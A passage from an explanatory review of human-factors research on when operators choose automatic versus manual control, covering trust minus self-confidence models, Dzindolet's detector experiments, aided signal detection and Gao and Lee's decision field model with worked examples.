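| Situation | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Chance of automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 8 | 7 | +1 | 73% |
| Fault in automatic control | 5 | 7 | −2 | 12% |
| Fault in manual control | 8 | 4 | +4 | 98% |
| Fault that affects both | 5 | 3 | +2 | 88% |

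The last row explains the puzzle from 1992. Trust falls from 8 to 5, yet the operator becomes more likely to use automatic control because self-confidence has fallen further. Judged by the trust ratings alone, the operator's behavior would seem irrational.

The rule resembles the comparison of expected costs, but it does not account separately for effort or for how serious an error would be. Ratings of self-confidence might partly reflect effort, if people who find manual work tiring also feel less able to do it well, but the rule gives no way to tell how much.

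### The time-series model

The logit curve treats each choice as if it were the operator's first. In practice, people who have the pump on automatic tend to leave it there, and some lean towards one mode throughout. Lee and Moray added both tendencies in a time-series model of how much an operator uses a controller. Its general form is:

*U*ₜ = *φU*ₜ₋₁ + *β*(*T*ₜ − *S*ₜ) + *γB* + error

*U*ₜ is the percentage of trial *t* that the operator spends on automatic control, *S*ₜ is self-confidence, and *B* is the operator's individual bias towards automatic or manual control. The weights *φ*, *β* and *γ* determine how much each term contributes. Here *φ* measures how much use, rather than trust, carries over from the previous trial.

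Suppose that half of the previous trial's use carries over, that each point of difference between trust and self-confidence adds 10 percentage points, and that bias adds 25. An operator whose trust leads by 2 points will settle at 90% automatic control. If a fault then puts self-confidence 2 points ahead, automatic control falls to 50% on the next trial, then to 30% and 20%, approaching 10%. The operator's behaviour therefore takes several trials to reflect an immediate change in opinion. Raising the bias from 25 to 30 points would raise this operator's long-run use by 10 points in both cases.

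In John Lee's thesis, the model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used each controller. That is a very good fit for human behaviour, and a large part of the reason for the rule's influence. But the percentages cover the whole model, including past use and individual bias, so they don't show how much trust and self-confidence explain on their own. If one operator always used manual control and another always used automatic control, past use and individual bias could predict nearly everything they did, even if trust and self-confidence had no effect.

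In the third experiment in the thesis, the individual biases that Lee obtained from the model corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. The biases therefore seem to reflect something real that operators brought with them, rather than just unexplained differences between people. The experiment also showed that the model could describe the use of automation under different faults. Parasuraman and Riley nevertheless concluded from the wider literature that the use of automation is hard to predict, because individual differences are large and the factors interact.

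Stable habits may be common wherever people can choose their level of automation. According to Patton, a 2016 study by Chavaillaz and colleagues found that people who could select among several levels tended to pick one and stay with it. For such people, trust and self-confidence may matter mainly when they first choose a level, and again after a fault serious enough to make them reconsider.

### The same controller as a machine or a human partner

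If people weigh trust against self-confidence when they delegate to a machine, they may do the same with a colleague. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, tested this in two process control experiments. Participants ran a simulated plant and could hand some of its subsystems to an auxiliary controller. The controller was the same for everyone, but some participants believed it was automated and others believed it was another person.

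In the first experiment, trust was related to delegation in the same way in both conditions, but less strongly when participants thought their partner was human. This gives some support to Muir's decision to borrow a theory of trust between people. It also suggests that the theory leaves out part of what happens between colleagues, because something other than trust in the partner had more influence when the partner seemed human.

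In the second experiment, delegation to a human partner depended strongly on how trustworthy participants thought they would appear to that partner. This made no such difference when they delegated to automation. People who hand a job to a colleague may wonder what the colleague will think, a concern that doesn't arise with an automatic pump. *The dynamics of trust* concludes that human teams would benefit if people knew more accurately how others see them.

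Faults in the automation reduced trust, and fault-free running restored it. Kelly and colleagues report that self-confidence followed a similar pattern. This complicates the rule, which weighs trust against self-confidence. If a fault also makes operators doubt themselves, the fall in self-confidence offsets part of the fall in trust, and they may keep delegating to a controller they have just seen fail.

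Lewandowsky and colleagues thought that the sudden loss of trust after a fault made sense in an industrial plant and could be essential in some emergencies. A pilot, for instance, may have to act at once when the automation fails. A model in which use lags behind trust is less reassuring, since an operator can stop trusting a controller and still be slow to switch it off.

### Fault management under time pressure

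Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) studied people managing faults in a continuous process while an automated system offered diagnoses. They varied how reliable the diagnoses were and how quickly the faults developed. As in the earlier work, trust depended strongly on the system's reliability. But self-confidence hardly differed between reliable and unreliable systems, so it could explain little of any difference in how people used them.

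Kelly and colleagues report that the two ratings also had different causes. False diagnoses, real or perceived, reduced trust, while accidents reduced self-confidence. They suggest that this differs from what Lewandowsky and colleagues found because the results depend on how easily operators can separate their own effect on the system from that of the automation. A wrong diagnosis is plainly the machine's mistake. But in a plant where an operator and a controller both affect the temperature of the milk, either could be at fault for a bad result, so it may lower both the operator's trust in the controller and their self-confidence.

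An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999), studied automation that can take over decisions when time is short. Trust declined when the automation made an error, and also when it was right but a person disagreed with it. People who are confident in their own wrong diagnosis will thus see a correct one as an error and trust the automation less. Self-confidence can therefore affect trust itself, as well as the difference between the two.

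Itoh and colleagues also studied automation that took safety actions without letting people intervene. Trust held steady when the automation was completely reliable, but tended to decline when it was highly reliable but made occasional errors. Being able to override a machine gives people some protection against its rare mistakes, so it is reasonable to demand more reliability from a machine that allows no override.

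In some emergencies, operators have no time to weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) discusses an engine failure during takeoff. Pilots should abort if the aircraft is below a critical speed and continue otherwise, but they have only one or two seconds to recognise the failure, judge the situation and act. Inagaki built a probabilistic model in which the sensor can give false alerts and the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate. He compared the expected losses when the pilot decides with those when the computer decides.

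When the aircraft is well below the critical speed, the pilot should decide how to respond to an alert, because there is still time to notice that it is false. Just before the critical speed, if the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide, because even a pilot who is rightly confident of making the correct decision may make it too late. Between these two points, the better choice depends on the circumstances. Better displays help, but in an experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with them than when authority shifted between person and computer.

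### Does self-confidence cause the switch?

John Lee's results show that the use of automation correlates with the difference between trust and self-confidence. They don't establish that gaining confidence makes an operator switch to manual control, because the ratings and the choices came from the same trials. As with Muir and Moray's correlations, the influence could also run the other way. Someone who has just controlled the pump by hand without trouble will feel more confident, and someone who has left it on automatic may say they trust it to justify their choice.

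Self-confidence may also be a proxy for real ability. A fault in manual control worsens an operator's results and lowers their confidence, and either could cause the switch to automatic control. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to such faults, but it cannot show whether they switch because they doubt their own skill or because they watch the score and use whichever mode gives the better result.

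Patton's experiments are helpful here because they have many more participants and test the rule outside process control. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, point out that Lee and Moray's task is unusual and may not represent consumer automation, which seldom needs constant monitoring or has such serious consequences.

In Patton's first experiment, about 150 students had to dispatch trucks as they filled with packages while matching package codes on the other half of the screen. They tried the task with and without an automatic alert that told them when to dispatch a truck and was right about 86% of the time. They then chose twice whether to use it. Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did, but trust did not differ between those who chose it once and those who chose it twice. Self-confidence and the gap between self-confidence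 and trust both differed between all three groups, and self-confidence was lowest in those who chose the alert twice.

The rule therefore held in broad terms, but people did not switch at the exact point it predicts. On a ten-point scale, average self-confidence was about one point higher than average trust, so most students should have chosen to work without the alert. Instead, 55% to 60% of the choices were for the alert. One likely reason is that students still dispatched every truck themselves and could ignore the alert, so turning it on was a much smaller commitment than leaving a pump to a controller. A seven for trust also need not mean the same thing as a seven for self-confidence, so it is risky to read much into the point where the two ratings are equal.

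The second experiment gives weaker support. Fifty people recruited online tried to pick out a hostile ship among several moving ones, with an optional aid that highlighted suspects. Use of the aid had a correlation of 0.25 with trust alone and 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and subtracting self-confidence raised the variation explained only from about 6% to 7%. Patton counts this as agreement with Lee and Moray, but some participants with high trust and low self-confidence never used the aid, and some with low trust and high self-confidence did.

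In these tasks, skill alone did not explain the link between self-confidence and use of automation. In the ship task, accuracy without the aid had practically no correlation with use of the aid (0.007). The truck task had an easy and a hard version, and students did worse at the hard one without feeling much less confident. Patton also cites 1995 work by Victor Riley, in which self-confidence influenced the use of automation but poorly predicted how well people did. Operators who have run the same plant dozens of times and seen their score after each run may know their own ability much better.

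People's choices could also have influenced their ratings, because Patton asked for the ratings after the choice to keep the questions from affecting it. The ratings cannot explain why students who had first done the truck task by hand chose the alert more often than those who had started with it, since the gap between trust and self-confidence was almost identical in the two groups. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the alert easier to see. In the fault management study of 2000, people who began with manual control were more self-confident, which by the rule should have led them to use automation less.

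Ratings of trust in an aid and of self-confidence may not be separate quantities. Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to recognise pictures they had seen before. On each trial, participants answered on their own, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and then rated their trust. A correct recommendation raised trust more when their own first answer had been wrong. A wrong recommendation lowered trust somewhat more when their first answer had been right, though this effect was marginal. Trust in the aid thus already included a comparison with the person's own performance, so subtracting self-confidence from trust partly counts that comparison twice.

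Self-confidence does not always compete with trust. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* cites newer research in which more self-confident people better matched their trust to what the automation could do. This is plausible because people who know a task well are better placed to notice a machine's errors. Training that raises an operator's confidence could then lead to more manual control with a poor controller and less with a good one, which simply subtracting self-confidence from trust would not predict.

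To test whether confidence itself makes operators switch, an experimenter would have to change their confidence and hold everything else constant. For example, two groups of equally skilled operators could run the same plant with the same controller, but one group could be given falsely low scores for their manual control. If that group then used the automation more, differences in skill or in the quality of the automation could not explain it.

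## Experiments that vary automatic accuracy and manual difficulty separately

Experimenters can make the automation fail more often while the manual task stays the same, or make the manual task harder while the automation stays the same. Trust and self-confidence are judgments about these conditions, which are easier to change than an operator's self-confidence alone. If people then switch between automatic and manual control, the new conditions must be the cause, because the experimenter chose them. Researchers cannot establish this from ratings, because using a controller can itself change how people rate it.

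The most informative experiments combine every level of automatic accuracy with every level of manual difficulty. If people consider only the automation's accuracy, someone who succeeds 40% of the time by hand should use a controller that is right 60% of the time as much as someone who succeeds 80% of the time by hand. If people compare the controller's accuracy with their own, the first person should use it much more. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities if they vary only the controller's accuracy.

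Even a crossed design cannot show that performance affects the choice through self-confidence, since harder manual work changes both.

### Following a line by hand or automatically

In *Experimental Investigation of Calibration and Resolution in Human-Automation System Interaction*, Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues (2013) had people choose between automatic and manual control in two tracking tasks. In *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020) describe one of these tasks, line following, and combine its data with data from a later study, for a total of 63 participants.

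The participant has to keep a red circle, the "vehicle", on a black line that scrolls down the screen and bends at random. A warning appears whenever the vehicle leaves the line. In manual mode, the participant steers with the left and right arrow keys. In automatic mode, the computer steers along the shortest path through the bends while the participant watches. The participant can switch modes as often as they like by pressing the space bar.

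The experimenters made each mode worse by blocking some of its steering commands. A mode's capability is the share of its commands that reach the vehicle. The experimenters paired five levels of automatic capability with five levels of manual capability, both from 30% to 70%, for 25 combinations. Participants steered for 40 seconds in each combination, or about 17 minutes in all.

Capability is the percentage of commands that get through, not the percentage of time the vehicle is on the line. If every command got through, the vehicle could move two pixels sideways for each pixel the line scrolls. At 70% capability it averages 1.4 pixels, and at 30% it averages 0.6. Where the line runs at 45 degrees, the vehicle needs to move one pixel sideways per pixel of scrolling, so a mode with 50% capability barely keeps up. The shallowest stretches need about 1.7 pixels, more than even the best mode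 can manage. Both modes therefore fail at times in every condition, and participants have to work out which one fails less.

Participants adjusted their use of automation fairly well to the capabilities of both modes. The share of time they spent in automatic mode rose with automatic capability and fell as manual capability rose. People therefore consider the manual alternative as well as the automation when choosing between them.

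Participants also switched modes more often when the capabilities were low. The rule that people weigh trust against self-confidence does not fully explain this. The difference between the modes is zero whether both have a capability of 30% or 70%, so a rule that uses only the difference would not predict more switching in either case. But participants soon have a reason to try the other mode when the current one performs poorly, and they have less reason to leave it when it performs well, even if the other is just as good. Morita and colleagues used a similar idea in the learning model they fitted to these data.

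In a separate test, 65 people who steered only by hand stayed on the line less than the automatic mode did at the same capability. Someone who divides their time equally between the two modes when both have 50% capability is therefore using the automation too little. To test for bias towards one mode, the researchers have to compare people's choices with each mode's actual performance, not its nominal capability.

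*Experimental Investigation of Misuse and Disuse in Using Automation System* (Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues, 2011) found no general tendency to misuse or disuse automation in two tracking tasks. However, participants' choices depended more on how well they did by hand than on how well the automation did. The 2013 study likewise found that people used the automation adequately but did not react equally to changes in automatic and manual performance. Their sensitivity to these changes was related to how much they used the automation.

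One explanation is that people notice failures more under manual control than under automatic control. Someone who presses a key and sees the vehicle fail to move knows at once that something is wrong, while someone watching the computer steer may not notice a missed command until the vehicle leaves the line. A person who usually steers by hand also has few chances to notice that the automation has improved. If this asymmetry holds elsewhere, making a manual task harder could increase the use of automation more than improving the automation by the same amount would.

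The short runs make the exact amount of automatic use hard to interpret. In 40 seconds, the participant meets only about 20 stretches of line. A sensible person might spend five seconds, an eighth of the run, trying a mode that turns out to be worse. Some use of the worse mode is needed to find out which is better, so not all of it should count as error.

As in the pasteurization plants, averages can hide large differences between people. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students an imperfect threat detector for 100 trials. In the last quarter of the experiment, 16 students accepted more than 90% of its alarms without checking and 15 accepted less than 10% that way, so the average of 54% describes hardly any of them. Similarly, average automatic use in the line-following task could rise smoothly because each person adjusts gradually, or because more and more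 people choose automatic control outright.

### Planning a route

Peter de Vries, Cees Midden and Don Bouwhuis (2003) used a less hurried task, in which participants planned routes either by hand or with an automatic planner. The researchers varied the errors in both modes and measured which mode participants chose. According to Morita and colleagues, the quality of both modes affected the choice, although participants could only estimate it from the results.

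Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, report that the gap between trust and self-confidence predicted the choice of mode very well in this experiment, but that participants also had a basic bias towards trusting their own abilities over the system's. The automatic planner would then need to be noticeably better than manual planning to be used as often. In the logit curve that John Lee and Moray used, such a bias corresponds to a negative *g*. If *g* is −1 and *h* is 1, trust has to exceed self-confidence by one point for the person to be equally likely to choose automatic or manual control.

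Feedback may partly explain why people would favour themselves in route planning but not in tracking. When tracking a line, people see a failure within a moment, while a route can be longer than necessary without looking wrong. People who plan a route also know why they chose each turn, and may give themselves credit for good reasons as well as good results. But the two tasks differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot establish the cause.

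### Students who turned down a better detector

Several experiments from the 1990s found a stronger preference for manual work. In Riley (1996), students favoured manual operation over automated control even when it was clearly not the best strategy. Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck (1999) told college students that an automated aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. Even so, 67% chose to ignore its decisions.

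Dzindolet and colleagues describe a similar procedure in more detail. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for three quarters of a second each. About half contained a soldier in camouflage. After each photograph, the students decided whether a soldier was there and rated their confidence, and only then saw the answer from an automated "contrast detector". Some also learned at the end how many errors they and the detector had made.

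The students could then earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials. They chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own.

The students lost little money by preferring their own decisions. Suppose a student made 40 errors in 200 trials and the detector made 20. On ten trials, the student could expect to earn $4.00 from their own decisions and $4.50 from the detector's, a difference of 50 cents. Many people might give up that much to be rewarded for their own work, but we can't conclude that they would do the same if a wrong decision could kill someone.

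Unlike most decisions to delegate, this choice also involved no labour. The ten trials seem to have come from the photographs the students had already judged, so the detector could not save them effort. That makes the experiment a cleaner test of how people respond to accuracy, but it also removes one of the main reasons for using automation. The results therefore probably overstate how often people would reject a better machine in tiring work.

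The students' written explanations suggest several motives. In one experiment, 23% of the students who relied on themselves wrote that they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves. Others thought it would be wrong to take credit for someone else's work. One wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". About 17% of those with an automated aid gave a moral reason, compared with 44% of those whose aid was another person. Among students who had learned that they and the detector were about equally accurate, 71% said that relying on it would not earn them more. They were right, so their choice was not disuse, but it does show that students prefer to rely on themselves when the two options are equal.

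Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments in 2002 that used larger groups than the pasteurization experiments, with nearly 275 students in total. They studied how people compare an aid's ability with their own and whether people rely on automated aids as they do on other people.

When Dzindolet and colleagues asked the students to predict how many errors an aid would make in 200 trials, they initially expected about 14 from an automated aid and 46 from a previous participant. A detector that is right 90% of the time makes 20 errors in 200 trials, so it disappoints its users even if it is much more accurate than they are.

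In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), participants at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Participants who were told why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. An explanation can therefore increase reliance without helping users tell a good aid from a bad one.

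People reacted differently when they saw the detector's decision before making their own. In another experiment with the Fort Sill photographs, Dzindolet and colleagues told students that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. After seeing its decision, the students could take as long as they liked to answer. They were wrong on 27% of the photographs where the detector was wrong, and on 13% of those where it was right. This gap suggests that the detector's decisions swayed them, unless its errors fell on harder photographs.

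Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast to automation bias, which can occur only if the machine's answer comes first. But the students also faced a different question in each procedure. Someone who is unsure about one photograph may accept a hint, but later refuse to let the detector's answers replace all of their own. The same group may therefore appear to over-use or under-use automation depending on whether the experimenter offers it as advice or as a replacement.

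### Misjudging the better option and rejecting it knowingly

A student who turns down a better detector may not believe it is better, or may believe it is and turn it down anyway. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* calls the first an appraisal error and the second an action error. Later work, such as *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (Cornelius, 2025), calls the second an intent error.

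The two errors need different remedies. Telling an operator how accurate a controller is may correct an appraisal error, but it won't help an operator who already knows this.

Feedback can separate misjudgment from intent errors. If the experimenter tells people how many errors they and the machine have made, those who only misjudged the options should change their minds, and most of the remaining disuse should come from intent errors. Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce (2000) tried this with the photographs. They gave students feedback about the detector's superior performance after each trial, at the end of the 200 trials, or both. Disuse fell, so at least some of it had come from misjudgment.

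But the 67% in the study by Moes and colleagues and the 81% in Dzindolet's had also received feedback, and they still relied on themselves. Many of them probably knew which option was better and rejected it, but others may not have believed the figures they were given. A student might put the detector's record down to luck, or expect to improve with practice. Luck is a poor explanation, because if a student and a detector were equally accurate, a gap as large as 40 errors to 20 would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. Still, students who don't make this calculation may doubt the figures in good faith, and their mistake would then be one of appraisal.

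A sharper test would ask people to estimate their own error rate and the detector's just before they choose. People who say the detector is better but still reject it are making an intent error, whatever the experimenter has told them. If they reject it after saying they are better, they are making an appraisal error, and their choice is reasonable given that estimate.

In *Automation Usage Decisions*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007) combined feedback with scenario training that targeted intent errors. Operators made the best choices when they received both. This suggests that neither kind of error explains all of the disuse, and that organisations can't eliminate it by publishing accuracy figures alone.

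Whether an intent error is a mistake depends on what the person wants. A student who keeps their own answers has chosen badly if their only goal is to earn as many coupons as possible, but may have chosen well if they also want to be rewarded for their own performance. An operator responsible for other people's safety has much less room to act on such preferences.

### When the task gets harder

The line-following experiment made manual control worse without affecting the automation. In practice, conditions that make a task harder for people often make it harder for automation too. Fog hides a ship from the lookout and may also confuse an automatic system that relies on cameras. People therefore have more reason to use automation when a task is harder, but the automation may also be less trustworthy then.

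People respond to how difficult they think a task is, which may differ from its real difficulty. Zhang and colleagues describe visual search experiments by Schwark and others in which participants used an automated aid more when the task was labeled "difficult", whatever its real difficulty. This is good evidence that belief alone can affect delegation, because the label didn't change the task. But when tasks labeled "difficult" also offered higher rewards, participants relied more on their own abilities.

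Rewards make people less likely to rely on the aid, even though higher stakes favour the more accurate option, which on a hard task is often the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues had anticipated this result, because in their framework valuable rewards and serious penalties make people work harder, and people willing to work hard are less inclined to delegate.

Actual differences in difficulty may also need to be large before people act on them. When Patton had participants find hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, their use of the optional aid differed only between the easiest and hardest levels. In another experiment with the same task, use of the aid depended on how much work participants felt they had to do. These results, together with Schwark's results with labels, may explain why Patton's students did not use the alert more in the harder truck task, since they did not feel much less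 confident about it.

#### Mistakes that look easy to avoid

People lose trust in automation especially quickly when it fails at something they find easy. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an aid that missed either easy targets or difficult ones. Those who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. A second experiment found similar effects whether the aid missed easy targets or raised false alarms on easy trials.

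Zhang and colleagues say this is because errors on easy tasks are more noticeable. If people cannot find a hard target themselves, they may never learn that the aid missed it too. People may also assume that an aid that fails at an easy problem must be worse at hard ones. That is a sensible assumption about other people, but a machine can fail at tasks people find trivial and still do well at ones they find difficult.

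The loss of trust can make people reject the more useful aid. Suppose there are 50 easy and 50 hard targets, and a person finds all of the easy ones but only half of the hard ones. The first aid misses ten easy targets and finds all the hard ones. The second finds all the easy targets and misses ten hard ones. Both are 90% accurate. If neither raises false alarms, and the person can tell which problems are easy, they can find all 100 targets with the first aid by doing the easy problems themselves and following the aid on the rest. With the second aid, they will find about 95. The aid that misses easy targets is therefore more useful, but it is the kind that people in these experiments trusted less.

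#### More need for help, and worse help

Difficulty affected both the person and the aid in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). Students steered a simulated ship to avoid another one, and an aid called Caskade advised them to turn left or right. In the second experiment, with 56 students, a problem was hard if both turns would leave similar distances between the ships. The researchers made Caskade err more often on hard problems because a real system would also make more errors on them. Students received a score after every trial, so they could learn how good the advice had been.

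| Difficulty | Trials | Correct advice | Students who followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 100% | 80.6% |
| Moderate | 11 | 73% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | about 59% | 64.3% |

Pharmer and colleagues had predicted that students would depend on Caskade more when the problem was harder, but the students depended on it less. They followed even its correct advice less on hard problems than on moderate ones, so they were not just spotting more of its errors. They seem to have become more suspicious of its advice on hard problems in general, which makes sense given how often that advice was wrong.

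Difficulty and Caskade's accuracy changed together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of difficulty. It also can't show whether students were right to reject so much advice on hard problems. Following Caskade on those problems was still better than guessing between left and right, but students who could judge the ships' paths correctly 70% of the time would have done better alone. On easy problems, students were wrong to reject almost a fifth of Caskade's advice, since all of it was correct.

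Half of the students also saw a confidence level for each of Caskade's recommendations. This made no detectable difference to how often they followed the recommendations, perhaps because the confidence levels were not very informative. They understated Caskade's accuracy on easy problems, where it displayed 75% to 80% and was always right, and overstated it on hard ones, where it displayed 65% to 69% and was right about 59% of the time.

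In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people decided whether a signal was present, with and without an aid. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid separately between participants, then compared each group's accuracy with that of someone who combined their own evidence and the aid's advice perfectly. All groups fell short of this standard, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult, which is when an aid can help most.

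People doing such a task should ideally give the aid more weight when it is more reliable and when their own evidence is weaker. Suppose someone thinks a signal is absent, but the aid indicates that it is present. If the aid is equally accurate for both answers and its errors are independent of the person's, we can combine the two judgements by multiplying their odds. A person who is 80% sure that the signal is absent puts the odds at 4 to 1 against it. An aid that is 85% accurate gives odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, that the signal is present. The combined odds are 5.7 to 4 in favour of the signal being present, a probability of about 59%, so the person should change their answer.

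| Accuracy of an aid that reports a signal | Person is 80% sure there is none | Person is 60% sure there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 50% |
| 85% | 59% | 79% |
| 96% | 86% | 94% |

Someone who treats every aid as if it were 60% accurate will rightly keep their answer in the first row of the middle column and wrongly keep it in the other two rows. They are equally reluctant to follow every aid, but this hurts their performance more as the aid improves. Bartlett and McCarley found this pattern in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, which tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, but people used the 60% aid most appropriately, because it deserved little weight.

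These results are consistent with people responding to both reliability and difficulty, as the participants in the line-following task did, but too little. Researchers who test only whether people use a better aid more would then judge them sensible, and would miss the under-use that appears when people's performance is compared with the best possible.

Zhang and colleagues also varied difficulty and reliability separately, but measured speed as well as accuracy. Thirty-six students classified shapes as circles or ellipses, and in two of three sessions an aid suggested the answer. One aid was right 82% of the time and the other 50%, which is no better than chance. The students answered more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid at all. The better aid helped somewhat on difficult shapes, but it did not make their decisions more efficient overall. When a second experiment mixed aids of different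 reliability at random, the results depended less on an aid's reliability and more on whether the particular suggestion was correct.

Zhang and colleagues excluded four students from the first experiment because these students were wrong more than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was also wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task, but a student who relied heavily on the aid would produce the same pattern. Such reliance might even be a good strategy when a shape is hard to classify and the aid is right 82% of the time. The exclusion may therefore have removed some of the students who relied on the aid most, and made the remaining students look more independent than the original group.

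## Mathematical models of switching between automatic and manual control

Operators' choices between automatic and manual control can lag behind changes in the machine. Lee and Moray's 1994 time-series model describes such a lag, but it uses each trial's ratings of trust and self-confidence as inputs. Later models calculate operators' opinions and switches from how well each mode works. Researchers can use them to simulate cases that are hard to observe, such as a controller that recovers while nobody is using it.

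### Extended decision field theory

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) adapts the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend's theory of how a person makes a single decision. In the original theory, the person's attention moves between possible outcomes, and each moment of thought shifts their preference towards one option or the other. The person chooses an option once their preference for it passes a threshold.

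In Gao and Lee's example, automatic control loses 500 points if the automation has a fault and gains 500 if manual control has one. Manual control gains 200 in the first case and loses 200 in the second. An operator who gives 40% of their attention to a fault in the automation values automatic control at 100 points and manual control at −40, so their preference drifts towards automatic control. If they give that fault 60% of their attention, the values become −100 and 40, and their preference drifts towards manual control.

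A plant operator makes many such decisions, and each one affects what they see next. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that change with experience. Let *a* be the true capability of the automation on a scale from 0 to 1, and *A* the operator's belief about it. While the operator can see how the automation performs, the belief moves towards the truth:

*A*ₜ = *A*ₜ₋₁ + (*a*ₜ₋₁ − *A*ₜ₋₁) / *b*₁

While the operator cannot see it, the belief drifts back towards *A*₀, the belief they started with:

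*A*ₜ = *A*ₜ₋₁ + (*A*₀ − *A*ₜ₋₁) / *b*₀

The operator's belief about their manual capability, *M*, follows the same two equations. Trust *T* and self-confidence *S* then follow the beliefs with a delay, and the preference *P* is the difference between them:

*T*ₜ = (1 − *s*)*T*ₜ₋₁ + *sA*ₜ + noise

*S*ₜ = (1 − *s*)*S*ₜ₋₁ + *sM*ₜ + noise

*P*ₜ = *T*ₜ − *S*ₜ

An operator who is using manual control switches to automatic when *P* rises above a threshold *θ*, and one who is using automatic control switches to manual when *P* falls below −*θ*. The parameters have the following meanings:

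- *b*₁ is how hard it is to see a mode's performance. At 1 the display shows it perfectly, and at 10 the belief closes only a tenth of the gap at each step.
- *b*₀ is how long a belief lasts without new information. At 1 the operator returns at once to their first impression, and at very high values they hardly change their mind.
- *s* is how quickly trust and self-confidence follow belief. It corresponds to 1 − *φ* in the trust transfer function.
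- *θ* is the lead that one mode needs before the operator will change to it. Gao and Lee expect it to be larger when the decision is important or risky.
- The noise stands for everything else that affects trust and self-confidence, such as wandering attention.
- A sixth parameter, *z*, is the preference the operator starts with.

When the difference between trust and self-confidence is between −*θ* and *θ*, operators stay in their current mode. Two people with identical opinions can therefore make opposite choices because one began with the controller on and the other with it off. In the logit curve, by contrast, the same difference always gives the same chance of automatic control. The threshold also allows small errors to last. If *θ* is 0.27 and the automation is better than manual work by 0.2, an operator working by hand will continue to do so indefinitely unless noise pushes them over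 the threshold.

### A fault, a repair and a late return

Suppose *s* is 0.5, *θ* is 0.27 and the operator's manual capability is a constant 0.6, which they judge correctly. The automation's capability is 1.0 until a fault reduces it to 0.2. There is no noise and the display is perfect, so the operator's belief changes as soon as they see the fault. After the operator switches to manual control, someone repairs the controller.

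| Step | Belief about automation | Trust | Preference | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | Switches to manual |
| 4, repair visible | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.05 | Manual |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.825 | 0.225 | Manual |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.9125 | 0.3125 | Returns to automatic |

The operator knows about the fault from the first step but keeps using the faulty controller for two more steps, because trust lags behind belief and the threshold adds more delay. Switching back after the repair also takes three steps.

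Now suppose that the operator can see the automation's performance only while it is running. At step 3 they switch it off, believing that its capability is 0.2, so they cannot see the effect of the repair. If *b*₀ is 50, the belief moves a fiftieth of the remaining distance back to its initial value of 1.0 at each step, rising to 0.216 and then to about 0.232. It takes 35 steps for the operator to believe that the automation is as good as their own manual work, and 91 for the preference to pass 0.27. If they reconsidered once a minute, they would work by hand for an hour and a half even though the automation would perform much better.

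A reasonable reaction to a fault can turn into lasting under-use in this way. The operator was right to switch to manual control, and has no new evidence that would justify switching back. The operator eventually returns to automatic control because the memory of the fault fades and the first impression takes over, so the return would come at the same step even if the controller had not been repaired. In that case, the operator would notice the fault and switch to manual again three steps later.

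The outcome also depends on the operator's first impression. If the operator had originally expected a capability of 0.85, the preference would level off at 0.25 and they would never return to automatic control. Random fluctuations make permanent rejection less likely, since a brief rise in trust can lead the operator to turn the controller on and see that it works. The model does not include deliberate testing, so people who sometimes test a controller out of curiosity, or because a supervisor requires it, should return sooner than operators in the model.

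The same process can cause over-reliance. An operator who tries manual control during a fault in the manual equipment will do badly and go back to automatic. They may then stay in automatic long after manual control has become the better option, because they no longer see how well they would do manually.

### Testing the model on an orange-juice plant

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from See's 2002 thesis. Twenty-four people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurization plant in four-minute trials over three days. One control mode had increasingly large faults in the last ten trials of the second day, and the other mode had them in the last ten trials of the third. Half the participants heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the other half heard meaningless noise. The order in which the modes had faults also varied between participants, making four groups.

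Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators for 28 trials. The model explained 74% to 79% of the variance in the number of people who spent a given share of each trial in automatic control. However, they chose the parameter values partly by fitting them to these data, and did not then test them on other people.

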